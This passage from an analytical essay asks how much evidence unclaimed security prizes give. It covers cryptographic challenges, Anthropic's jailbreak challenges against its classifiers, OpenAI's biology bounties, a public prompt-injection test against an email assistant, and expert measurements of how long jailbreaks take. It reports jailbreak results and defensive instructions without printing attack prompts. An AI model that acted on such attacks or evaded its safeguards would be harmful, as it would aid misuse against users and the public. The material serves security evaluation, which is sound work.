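Many cryptographers would say that none of this is a problem for old systems, because confidence in them comes from decades of skilled people publishing everything they could find, including partial attacks, and not from prizes. SIKE complicates this argument. Experts had studied it in public for years and had a strong incentive to break a candidate for a world standard, yet an attack based on an old theorem broke it only weeks after it advanced to the competition's fourth round.

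A narrower form of the argument survives, which is that published analysis gave better reasons for doubt than the prize did, although it did not predict the collapse. Eleven years of study is much less than several decades, and NIST appeared to allow for this in July 2022, when it selected other algorithms for standardisation and kept SIKE back for further study. The partial results that preceded the break had also appeared in journals and at conferences, whereas the challenge's own record, one small instance solved and one unsolved, did not reflect them.

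Longer scrutiny doesn't rule out surprises either. The 2026 signature attack adapts a variant of the number field sieve that researchers proposed in 2007, so the idea was in print for 19 years before anyone showed that it made forging 1,024-bit signatures practical. The attack's creators wrote their code by hand, and one of them, Heninger, said that AI tools and GPUs would almost certainly reduce the cost further. Two months later DeepMind's agents reported doing so, and found that padding gives no protection if the attacker controls about half the data being signed. If AI systems are now doing part of the searching, the slow pace of discovery over the past 35 years is a less reliable guide to the next ten.

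Published analysis also excludes whatever people keep to themselves. The IBM team that designed the DES cipher in the 1970s knew about differential cryptanalysis but kept it secret at the request of America's National Security Agency (NSA). Academics published the technique around 1990, so for about fifteen years anyone relying on the open literature would have underestimated what a few people could do.

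For a week in late 2026, it seemed possible that an AI laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the rumour spread after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned hearing that one or more labs had a fast factoring method and Elon Musk said he had heard it too. The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reported that no such break had materialised. A laboratory that could factor numbers of that size could have proved it by posting a factor of RSA-2048.

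Nobody posted a factor, but this was only weak evidence against the rumour. A responsible laboratory with a fast factoring method would probably tell governments first and give banks and websites time to change their keys, while an irresponsible owner would use it. On 2 December the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed findings to the government that affected some current encryption, but it did not name the systems. An anonymous source told the Financial Times that RSA was not among them. If there is a 30% chance that the owner of such a method would publish a factor within a month of finding it, a month's silence gives a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, against the rumour, even though RSA-2048 is about as well designed as a challenge can be.

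## Prizes for breaking AI safeguards and assistants

Judging whether a chatbot has given dangerous help is harder than checking a factor of RSA-2048, which anyone can do with one division, because someone has to decide how much detail counts as help. The same prompt may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, and the developer may replace the model while the prize is on offer. But when an AI company sponsors the prize, every attempt passes through its servers, so it can estimate how much work went into the search much better than eWeek could at OpenHack III.

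### Anthropic's two challenges

Anthropic has run several challenges to test a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, which uses extra AI models to screen conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's message and another checks Claude's answer as it appears, and either can block the exchange.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first challenge, a two-month test of a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak,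 one that worked on all ten questions, would have earned up to $15,000.

No participant found a universal jailbreak. Of the 113 reports submitted, nine contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. At full detail, no report contained more than five, and the most successful participant got six by combining several reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for partial results, so participants were clearly trying and making some progress.

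The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which is far too strict for a commercial product. Its survival is therefore evidence about a safeguard that Anthropic would not have deployed in that form.

Sharma and colleagues also found that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the classifiers. They take this as a sign that the classifiers were harder to break, which is plausible. But the hours people spent fooling the grader are not evidence of how long the classifiers would have withstood attack.

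One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a deployment error that let up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) reach the user after a classifier had flagged the answer, and did not count it. Excluding it is reasonable if the question is whether the classifiers recognise dangerous answers. The report should still count as a success when judging whether the system could be broken as it was then running, because an attacker wouldn't care which component had failed.

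Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted as a win, because a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap (Willison, 2025). Sharma and colleagues' reason for the rule was that a person without expertise would need reliable help with many steps in a row. If a process has ten steps and a jailbreak gives a usable answer to each with an independent probability of 0.6, all ten answers are usable only 0.6% of the time. The rule suits an attacker without expertise, but Willison's objection holds for an expert who is missing one or two answers.

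In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a revised system in a challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and that four participants did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one winner's method a universal jailbreak and another's a borderline case. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

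| | First challenge | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after hearing which answers had passed | Automated grading during the attempt |
| Top prize | Up to $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

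Anthropic had also promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels by any method. In the end, it paid all four winners a total of $55,000.

### One success in 3,700 hours

These results look like a safeguard that held followed by one that broke, but the difference could easily be luck. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the demo. The probability that 3,000 hours produce none is

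e^(−3,000/3,700) = 0.44

The first challenge would therefore have gone unclaimed 44% of the time even if the prototype had been no harder to break than the demo system. Another way to compare the two doesn't require assuming a rate. If they were equally hard to break and one universal jailbreak turned up in 6,700 hours across both systems, there was a 55% chance that it would be in the demo, which accounted for 55% of the hours.

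By the rule of three, no success in 3,000 hours gives a 95% upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. The demo's rate is well below that bound, so the first result gave no reason to expect the second challenge to go unclaimed. If "practical" means that a jailbreak takes 3,700 hours to find on average, a practical attack had a 44% chance of producing no success in 3,000 hours. The first result therefore counted against practicality by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.44, or about 2.3. At that ratio, an observer who was 50% confident that the attack was practical should have dropped to about 31%.

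This calculation is very uncertain because it relies on a rate estimated from a single success. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one success per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours (the 95% interval). The prototype's chance of surviving 3,000 hours would have been about 1% at the first rate and 98% at the second.

The hours are also estimates, which Sharma and colleagues derived from usage logs calibrated with participants' own reports. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours. Their central estimate for the first challenge is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using that central estimate changes the 44% to 28%.

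The two systems and the conditions also differed. The prototype was stricter, which probably made it harder to break. Anthropic points out that entrants in the demo quickly learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The demo also offered no prize for its first two days.

All four wins came in the last two days, which suggests that the rate was not constant. If the hours had been spread evenly over the week and each win had been equally likely to come at any time, the chance of this would have been less than 1%. Perhaps the prizes brought in more capable people or persuaded entrants to work longer, or entrants may have needed several days to learn how the classifiers behaved. If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it could truthfully have announced that nobody had passed.

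Because participants learn as they work, their total hours are also a poor measure of effort. The 339 participants averaged 11 hours each. If an attack takes a skilled person 30 hours of continuous work, no number of people who each stop after 11 hours will find it.

### A bounty that missed a jailbreak

Anthropic then tested four later designs, with maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which give a rare chance to check what a bounty misses. The first design was a version of the original pair of classifiers. The second used a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. The third saved money by having a cheap classifier pass suspicious exchanges to a better one. The fourth, meant for production, also used signals from inside the chatbot.

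| System | Queries | Attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system. At the original pair's rate, 569,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.3 universal jailbreaks, and none only 4% of the time, so the bounty was fairly good evidence that the new system was harder to break. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

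There is less evidence about the production system, which participants attacked for an estimated 1,736 hours. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, looser than the bound from the first challenge. If the production system had been only as strong as the original pair, there would still have been about a one-in-three chance that its 198,000 queries produced no universal jailbreak.

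Cunningham and colleagues mainly compare the systems by how often an attack worked on at least six questions, and the production system has the lowest rate. At the original pair's rate, it would have had 3.7 such attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. It may well be the strongest of the four, but this comparison doesn't establish that. Anthropic had also replaced half the questions by then and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks, so the two groups of participants weren't doing quite the same task.

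The people who found the four universal jailbreaks for the original pair reported spending 27 hours on average, and the one for the second system took 100 hours. Those figures are far below 3,700 hours because they leave out everyone who failed. If 1% of the hours in the public demo came from people able to find a universal jailbreak, those people found one in a total of 37 hours, a rate a hundred times that of the whole crowd. The crowd's rate is therefore a poor guide to how long the attack would take a specialist.

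### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has offered prizes for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025, when its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks. The first person to get all ten questions answered with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat, would earn $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would earn $10,000. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the offer that autumn for a new model and added that the winning prompt must not trigger moderation.

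OpenAI's April 2026 bounty for GPT-5.5 reduced the number of questions to five and covered the model only in Codex Desktop. It no longer listed the $10,000 prize, although OpenAI could still reward partial wins at its discretion. In July, OpenAI raised the main prize to $50,000, extended the programme to GPT-5.6 and announced that testing of GPT-5.5 would end on 27 July.

The requirement for a single prompt excludes many useful attacks, because a real attacker could use a different prompt for each question or work towards an answer over a long conversation. In Anthropic's demo, four people got every question answered, but only one of them had a clearly universal method, or two if the borderline case counts. If the same share of successful attacks on OpenAI's models would qualify for the main prize, m is between 0.25 and 0.5 for each attack. Unless several people succeed, the likelihood ratio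 is then at most 1.3 at the low end of that range and 2 at the high end.

The secrecy matters more to outsiders. Like the April 2026 round, the other rounds required a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the results of any of them. Outsiders can't tell whether the money was paid, how many people took part or how long they worked. If a win had a 10% chance of becoming public, the lack of a known winner would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, even if every other factor were 1, and would move an observer from 50% to 47%.

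The changes to the terms are weak evidence of whether anyone had won. OpenAI may have doubled the prize because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, because somebody had won and it wanted more reports like that one, or because newer models could do more harm. Halving the number of questions is just as ambiguous. OpenAI's silence might be slight evidence that somebody had won, since a company whose bounty had gone unclaimed would have a good reason to advertise the fact.

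Outsiders can learn more about the same products from tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. In an update on this work, OpenAI reports that AISI began testing prototypes in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to repairs. Skilled testers with special access had therefore already found flaws in both products' safeguards, and the bounties tested the safeguards after those repairs.

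OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks automatically. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, puts the computing used at more than 700,000 GPU-hours. A search of that size probably removed many of the easier attacks before outside testers began. But the number of hours doesn't show how thorough the search was, because that depends on how often it finds jailbreaks known to exist.

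### An assistant that received 6,000 hostile emails

Safeguards against jailbreaks are meant to stop a user from misusing a model. AI assistants also face prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to make the assistant act against its user by hiding instructions in material it reads. An assistant that reads email is especially exposed because anyone can send it a message.

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes hackmyclaw, a public test held in February 2026. Irarrázaval gave an assistant called Fiu an email address and a file of secrets. About fifteen lines of instructions told it never to reveal the file, and never to run commands or take certain other actions because an email asked it to. He then invited readers of a programmers' forum to make it leak the file. After three days, 1,600 senders had sent 4,000 emails. By the end, about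 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and the prize had reached $1,000, but nobody had obtained the secrets.

By the rule of three, one more such email would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding. Several features of the test make that bound too unreliable to reassure someone with a similar assistant.

Fiu did not answer every email, because replies cost money. Replies would have shown attackers what to change. Most of the attacks Irarrázaval saw were single messages, and he considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with an assistant more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once. Limiting replies is realistic for an assistant that never writes to strangers without its owner's approval, but not for one that handles customer enquiries.

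Fiu also appears to have recognised the test. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails as probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". The attempts were therefore not independent, since each crude attack could make the assistant more likely to skip the next email. A normal inbox, by contrast, might contain one hostile message among hundreds of harmless ones.

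If only the first 500 emails are evidence about an unsuspecting assistant, the upper bound on the leak rate rises to 0.6%. The test result would then be consistent with an attacker getting up to six leaks on average by sending one email to each of 1,000 such assistants. Even 500 is generous, because Fiu had already read hundreds of attacks by then.

Suspicion also makes an assistant less useful, which the number of leaks does not measure. An assistant that ignored all its email would never leak anything, and a chatbot that refused every question would pass any jailbreak contest. A fairer test would include ordinary requests and check that the assistant still handles them.

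Fiu ran on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Irarrázaval calls Anthropic's most capable at the time. He thinks the model's capability is probably why nobody succeeded, and he would include weaker models in another test.

The result also depends on which attacks are used. In OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol has a perfect score against one set of known prompt injections, hidden in material from connected services. Against stronger attacks aimed at web searches and function calls, it scores 0.91, failing nearly one time in ten, while the older GPT-5.1 scores 0.42.

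Few specialists would have worked long for the $1,000 prize. At $250 an hour, it pays for four hours of work, and fewer once an entrant allows for the chance of winning nothing. The senders averaged three emails each.

How much the test shows depends on the kind of attack. For the crude attacks that hobbyists try, t is close to 1, and if the other factors are 0.95, d is 0.86 and the likelihood ratio is 7. For an attack that needs a specialist and several exchanges, if t and f are 0.3 and m and c are 0.9, d is 0.07 and the ratio is 1.08. All these values are guesses. The test was good evidence that this model resists obvious tricks, which would have been a surprising result a few years earlier, but it provided almost no evidence about determined attackers.

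Willison (2026) reached a similar view. The result surprised him, and he thought it matched his impression that AI companies' training is making prompt injection much harder. He still would not recommend deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts provide "no guarantees" against a more sophisticated approach. Irarrázaval is more optimistic when he writes that his simple instructions were enough, but he too leaves open what an attacker with time and motivation could do.

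### How long experts take

Professional testing avoids some of these problems because testers record how long they worked and publish their successes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its team has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, and that the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

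*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, gives more detailed figures. The time needed to jailbreak a model rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, and the latest models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. The extra protection covered only some subjects. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biology but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company that offers a prize for biology is therefore probably testing its best-defended subject, so an unclaimed prize there is little evidence about the model's protection on other subjects.

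Testers could still break safeguards against misuse for hacking in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version. A blog post by the vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the specific flaws testers reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

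Seven hours is about one five-hundredth of the 3,700 hours that Anthropic's public demo took to produce a universal jailbreak. The systems were different, so this ratio is only a rough guide. AISI's testers also have years of practice, methods from earlier tests and, in OpenAI's case, versions of the product configured for them. A well-funded attacker might match their practice and methods but would not have the specially configured versions.

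These times also make OpenAI's bounties harder to interpret. At $250 an hour, seven hours of work costs $1,750, so a 7% chance of collecting $25,000 would have been enough to justify trying. If AISI's figures applied to OpenAI's biology safeguards, somebody should have won. The non-disclosure agreement may have kept a win from becoming public. If nobody won, the safeguards may have been stronger than those AISI measured, or getting every answer from one prompt may be much harder than finding what AISI counts as a universal jailbreak.

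The research organisation FAR.AI measures the cost of jailbreaking a model in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack methods, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Breaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the subjects tested, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

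An unclaimed prize is supposed to establish a minimum cost for a stated method of attack, and that last figure comes close to doing so. FAR.AI calls it "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It simulated a low-effort attacker, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks for some models about tenfold. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the method matters. FAR.AI's toolkit found nothing against this model family, but AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks for it in every round before launch. OpenAI's repairs may explain some of the difference, and AISI's skill and access the rest.

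FAR.AI also argues that attackers will try another model if one refuses them, so the weakest widely available model matters most. If so, an unclaimed prize for breaking the strongest safeguard on the market gives little reassurance about AI-assisted attacks in general. The argument is weaker if the poorly protected models are also less capable, because breaking one would help the attacker less.

AISI's record suggests that a new safeguard very probably has a universal jailbreak that experts can find. Suppose an observer starts by putting this probability at 95%. Anthropic's results offer a rough value for d, the chance that participants find such a jailbreak if it exists. Its bounties and demo covered four systems known to have universal jailbreaks, and participants found them in all but the two-stage system. If d is 0.75, an unclaimed prize lowers the 95% to 83%. The true d is probably lower,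 because the public knows that the other three systems were breakable only because participants broke them. Any other system whose jailbreak participants missed would not be counted among the four.

Even a good estimate applies only to the version that people attacked. Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged throughout the demo, so all 3,700 hours went into the same target. It points out that in ordinary use it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and fix the flaws it finds, so a jailbreak might stop working soon after somebody uses it. A new model can also have new weaknesses. When OpenAI's bounty moved on from GPT-5.5 in July 2026, testers' work on that model became much weaker evidence about the model customers would use next.

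## Designing a challenge that is informative when nobody wins

A sponsor can decide in advance how much an unclaimed prize should show, then arrange the challenge so that it shows that much. The steps are best taken in this order:

1. State the attack, the attacker and the cost being tested.
2. Write down what a win would show, what an unclaimed prize would show, and how strongly.
3. Choose the rules, the prize, the duration and the judge.
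4. Record the effort while the challenge runs.
5. Publish the outcome, whatever it is.

Suppose a company stores customers' files in encrypted form and promises that even its own staff can't read them. A challenge could test the claim that specialists who control the server and have the source code would need more than 1,000 hours of work, on average, to find a way to read the files of a customer with a strong password. "Our storage is secure" would be too vague to test. The rules would have to give entrants the source code and control of a server, because the claim assumes attackers have both.

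The second step matters because a sponsor whose prize goes unclaimed will be tempted to present a result about one attack as evidence about the whole product. A document published at the start makes this harder. The company should also ask a critic to estimate the four factors in the detection probability. If the critic sees an even chance that the rules exclude the real attack, the company can easily fix the rules before the launch instead of having to defend them afterwards.

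The document should include a closing date. Otherwise a sponsor who can see entrants' progress could end the offer just as somebody was close to winning. Ozment proposes that sponsors commit to keeping the offer open until a minimum period has passed or entrants have claimed a minimum amount of money.

### How high the factors must be

The detection probability d is the product of four factors, so each factor has to be higher than the d the sponsor wants.

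| Likelihood ratio wanted | d needed | Each factor, if all four are equal | Skilled hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 690 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.974 | 2,300 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.987 | 3,000 |

The last column assumes that the attack takes 1,000 hours to find on average, that the hours are independent, and that the other three factors are 1.

A well-run challenge can realistically aim for a ratio of 3. A ratio of 10 requires each factor to have only about a one in 40 chance of failing. Strong factors can't always make up for a weak one. If there is a 20% chance that a success would never become an accepted public claim, the other three factors must average about 0.94 for a ratio of 3, and a ratio of 10 is impossible.

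Sponsors should therefore spend money on the weakest factor. Suppose the chance that a capable person tries is 0.5 and each of the other three factors is 0.9, so that d is about 0.36. Raising one of those three to 1 increases d to only 0.41, while raising the chance that a capable person tries to 0.9 increases it to 0.66.

### Buying the hours

By the rule of three, if about 3,000 independent hours of skilled work produce no success, we can claim with 95% confidence that the attack takes more than 1,000 hours on average. Those hours would cost $375,000 at Schneier's 1998 rate of $125 an hour, or $750,000 at $250 an hour.

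The cost rises in proportion to the number of hours claimed. Showing that an attack takes more than 100,000 hours would cost $37.5 million even at the lower rate, so this kind of testing can't support a claim that a system would withstand years of work by a large agency.

The calculation also assumes that each hour has the same chance of success. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues propose measuring security by the effort attackers spend before a breach, much as engineers measure reliability by the time before a failure. They point out that attackers learn about a system, abandon failed approaches and invent new ones, so the chance of success may change as they work.

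An attacker's chance of success per hour can rise or fall as the work goes on. Suppose an attacker guesses passwords without repeating any. If there are 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but after 900 failures the next guess has a 1 in 100 chance. A team that has run out of ideas becomes less likely to succeed, and its third 1,000 hours may add very little. It is usually better to hire three teams to work separately for 1,000 hours each than one team for 3,000, although each team must spend some of its time learning the product.

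If entrants care only about money and judge their chances correctly, their combined work will be worth no more than the prize multiplied by the chance that anybody wins it. A prize is therefore no cheaper on average than paying for the work directly, even though the sponsor pays only if somebody wins. If entrants see a 20% chance of a winner, attracting $375,000 worth of work takes a prize of about $1.9 million. The sponsor would pay it one time in five, for an average cost of $375,000. The more secure a system looks, the larger the prize has to be. If entrants saw only a 1% chance of a winner, it would have to be $37.5 million.

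A prize is good value when people want to do the work anyway, out of curiosity or for the reputation. It also suits a sponsor who wants many people with different skills to look briefly. Paid testing is better when the product is obscure, the work requires confidential access, or the sponsor needs to know how many hours people spent.

A sponsor can also combine the two by paying a few specialists to enter a public contest, which ensures that capable people try. The result can mislead if the specialists all use the same methods or would rather not embarrass a client. A bonus for success reduces the second risk.

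### Planting a flaw

Entrants may stay away because they doubt there is anything to find. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, propose that the sponsor insert a flaw and offer a reward for it, so that entrants know at least one flaw exists.

In one of their examples, a sponsor with a small budget invites two researchers to look for a real flaw. There is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. Without a planted flaw, each researcher has a 12% chance of taking part. Planting a flaw lets the sponsor raise that to 22% on the same budget. The chance that somebody finds the real flaw, if it exists, then rises from 12% to 21%.

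Gersbach and colleagues show that one planted flaw is enough to attract entrants, and that it should be as easy to find as possible. But a sponsor who wants to measure the detection probability needs a planted flaw that is as hard to find as the feared one. A report of a flaw that any entrant could find in an hour shows only that somebody took part. The harder flaw tests almost the whole process, because somebody has to try, succeed, satisfy the rules and get a report accepted.

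The storage company might plant ten hard flaws in its test copy. If entrants report eight, the best estimate of d is 0.8, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5. But ten is a small sample, so the 95% interval for d runs from 0.44 to 0.97, and the ratio could be from 1.8 to about 40. To be 95% confident that d is at least 0.9, the company would have to plant 29 flaws and receive reports of all of them. These figures assume that missing one flaw doesn't make entrants more likely to miss another.

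Planted flaws can also make a challenge look better than it is. Designers can plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of, and the real flaw may be of a kind nobody has considered. They may also misjudge how hard a planted flaw is to find, so it helps to try the flaws on a few outsiders first. And a flaw that exists only in a test copy is worth nothing to a criminal, so reports of it don't show that someone who found a real flaw would report it.

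Entrants need some assurance that the sponsor isn't passing off an embarrassing real flaw as a planted one. Gersbach and colleagues suggest publishing a cryptographic commitment at the start. This is a string calculated from the altered code. It reveals nothing about the code, and the sponsor can't later match it to different code. After the closing date, the sponsor reveals the code and anyone can check it against the commitment. A notary's statement could serve the same purpose. A zero-knowledge proof would convince entrants from the start that a flaw exists without showing them where, but producing one for practical software is still difficult.

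Planted flaws can also help reviewers handle the many invalid reports. Gersbach and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than a quarter of submissions to major bounty platforms were valid, and suggest that reviewers prioritize reports from people who have also found a planted flaw.

### Paying for less than a complete break

Paying for partial results lets a sponsor see how far entrants got and gives entrants a reason to continue. Failed attempts can also be valuable. Littlewood and colleagues note that someone who has ruled out most possible passwords has learned something another attacker would pay for. A sponsor could likewise pay for clear accounts of failed approaches, which would show what the search covered.

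Somebody has to review these accounts, and entrants may pad them. Small rewards can also draw people away from the main goal. Suppose entrants have 3,000 skilled hours to look for an attack that takes 1,000 hours to find on average. If half of those hours go to unrelated minor flaws, the chance of finding the attack falls from 95% to 78%.

The designers of the cipher Twofish took partial payment furthest by guaranteeing that somebody would win. They offered $10,000 for the best attack during the first round of the competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, according to Schneier on Security's *$10,000 Twofish Cryptanalysis Contest*. Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy won with *An Observation on the Key Schedule of Twofish*, a paper about the part of the cipher that expands the key.

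Guaranteeing that the best entry wins makes a prize worth much more to an entrant who doubts that a complete break is possible. Someone who sees a 1% chance of breaking a cipher would value a $10,000 prize for a break at $100, which pays for less than an hour of work. If the same prize is certain to go to one of ten entries with equal chances, it is worth $1,000 to each entrant and pays for eight hours.

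A sponsor who offers a prize for the best attack submitted always has to pay, but gets a description of that attack, and readers can judge how far it falls short of a practical one. That is more useful than a report that nobody won, though a weak best entry may only mean that few people tried. If ten entrants work eight hours each, the attack has had only 80 hours of effort. Twofish could attract far more than $10,000 worth of attention because it was a candidate for a major standard and analysts could publish what they found. An unknown company that copied the contest would not have that advantage, and would also need an outside judge, since choosing the best criticism takes more judgement than checking a recovered key.

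### Raising the prize over time

A sponsor who doesn't know what prize to offer can start low and raise it until somebody claims it. Schechter proposed this as a way to estimate the cost of breaking a system without overpaying. He argues that a tester who has found a flaw can't wait too long for a better price, because someone else may report it first.

How long a tester waits to report a flaw depends on how likely somebody else is to report it first. Suppose the reward is $20,000 and rises by $1,000 a day, and there is a 3% chance each day that somebody else will report the same flaw. Waiting another day raises the tester's expected payout until the reward reaches about $32,000, so somebody may already have a flaw even if nobody has claimed the reward at $25,000.

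For some products, the finder could wait much longer. Atefi and colleagues found that browser flaws are rarely rediscovered, and at that rate the finder would do best to wait until the reward passed $800,000. An announced closing date forces a decision, but every claim may then arrive in the last week.

Several finders might agree to wait for a higher reward. Ozment suggests keeping the number of testers secret, so that no group can be sure it has no rivals. This conflicts with publishing how much effort testers put in, but the sponsor can release those figures after the closing date. He also recommends a high reward at the start, because testers who have already learned the product are more likely to stay for later rounds.

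### Disclosing the design and choosing the judge

Publishing the design saves entrants from reverse-engineering it. The sponsor gives up almost nothing by doing this if the code is already open. Otherwise, publication may reveal trade secrets or help real attackers, and the sponsor may have to share the design only with people who sign an agreement. Publication can also mislead readers who assume that somebody has studied the code just because it was available.

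The test copy must also behave like the real system. Cloudflare's engineers missed the Heartbleed key leak partly because their test server had too little traffic, so the storage company should give its test server realistic traffic. The rules should not penalise early reporting. In the Project Zero Prize, some people who found single flaws held them back for other contests.

Ozment, building on Schechter's proposal, describes an outside judge who checks reports, ranks their severity, protects finders' identities and holds the prize money. This gives finders less reason to fear that the sponsor will reject a valid claim or refuse to pay. To keep the cost down, every report must include a program that exploits the flaw, and finders may have to pay a small fee. Both conditions discourage frivolous reports, but they may also discourage someone who has found a real flaw but not yet worked out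 how to exploit it.

An outside judge will usually know the product less well than its maker does and may not be competent to assess claims, as the Q-Day Prize showed. Before the launch, the sponsor should submit one claim known to be valid and another known to be false, without telling the judge which is which. If the judge gets either wrong, the sponsor can still change the procedure.

Organizers can use registration to count active testers. In Ozment's version, people who have registered with the judge for at least three months pay a lower fee. Anyone who finds a flaw by chance can still report it without registering.

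### Certificates that expire

In 2007 Lie and Satyanarayanan proposed handing the whole process to an independent certifying body. A vendor would choose the scenario, the period and the reward, and pay a fee smaller than the reward. The body's own experts would audit the product first. If they found a flaw, the process would end and the body would keep the fee. Otherwise, the body would advertise a public challenge and pay the first person to succeed. A product that survived would get a certificate listing the terms and an expiry date, typically a few years away. To renew it, the vendor would go through both stages again.

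The body would operate much like an insurer. Suppose it charges $50,000 for a challenge with a $200,000 reward and spends $20,000 on the audit. It breaks even if entrants win the reward on 15% of the products it opens to public challenge, so it has a strong reason to audit carefully. The audit may provide more evidence than the public challenge does. But the body also has a reason to reject claims, because each successful one costs it $200,000, so somebody else should judge them.

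Lie and Satyanarayanan did not settle how reward and duration relate to strength, but hoped that game theory would answer this. They guessed that a $1 million reward would attract more than ten times as many attackers as a $100,000 reward.

Google's later figures, which count reported flaws rather than attackers, give that guess mixed support. After the company raised its rewards in 2024, the average payment for a flaw of high or critical severity more than tripled, but Wang and colleagues found that monthly reports of such flaws rose by only 55%. Reports about the most sensitive domains rose much faster than the payments for them, though from a very small base. A larger reward may therefore do more to draw skilled people to a particular target than to increase the total amount of searching.

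Extra time adds less and less evidence of security, because researchers run out of flaws they can find and move to newer programmes. Maillart and colleagues found that existing programmes receive fewer reports when newer ones offer higher rewards. Dollars and months don't convert into security at a fixed rate, so a certificate should also state how many hours skilled people spent looking for flaws. "A few years" also now looks too long for most software, since a new AI model can make flaws much easier to find within months.

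Collusion can corrupt the result in either direction. Lie and Satyanarayanan recognised that a vendor might plant a weakness and share the reward with a friend. Ozment worries that an employee might do the same with an outside tester, and suggests legal penalties and undercover checks.

A prize can go unclaimed even though the vendor knows of a working attack, because the vendor can pay the finder to keep quiet. If a certificate is worth $1 million in sales and the reward is $200,000, the vendor can offer the finder $400,000 for silence and both come out ahead. The deal is less attractive if somebody else might report the flaw, but this is a weak deterrent when few people find the same flaw. Such deals are harder to arrange if finders can report directly to the certifying body without the vendor learning who they are.

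### Reporting the result

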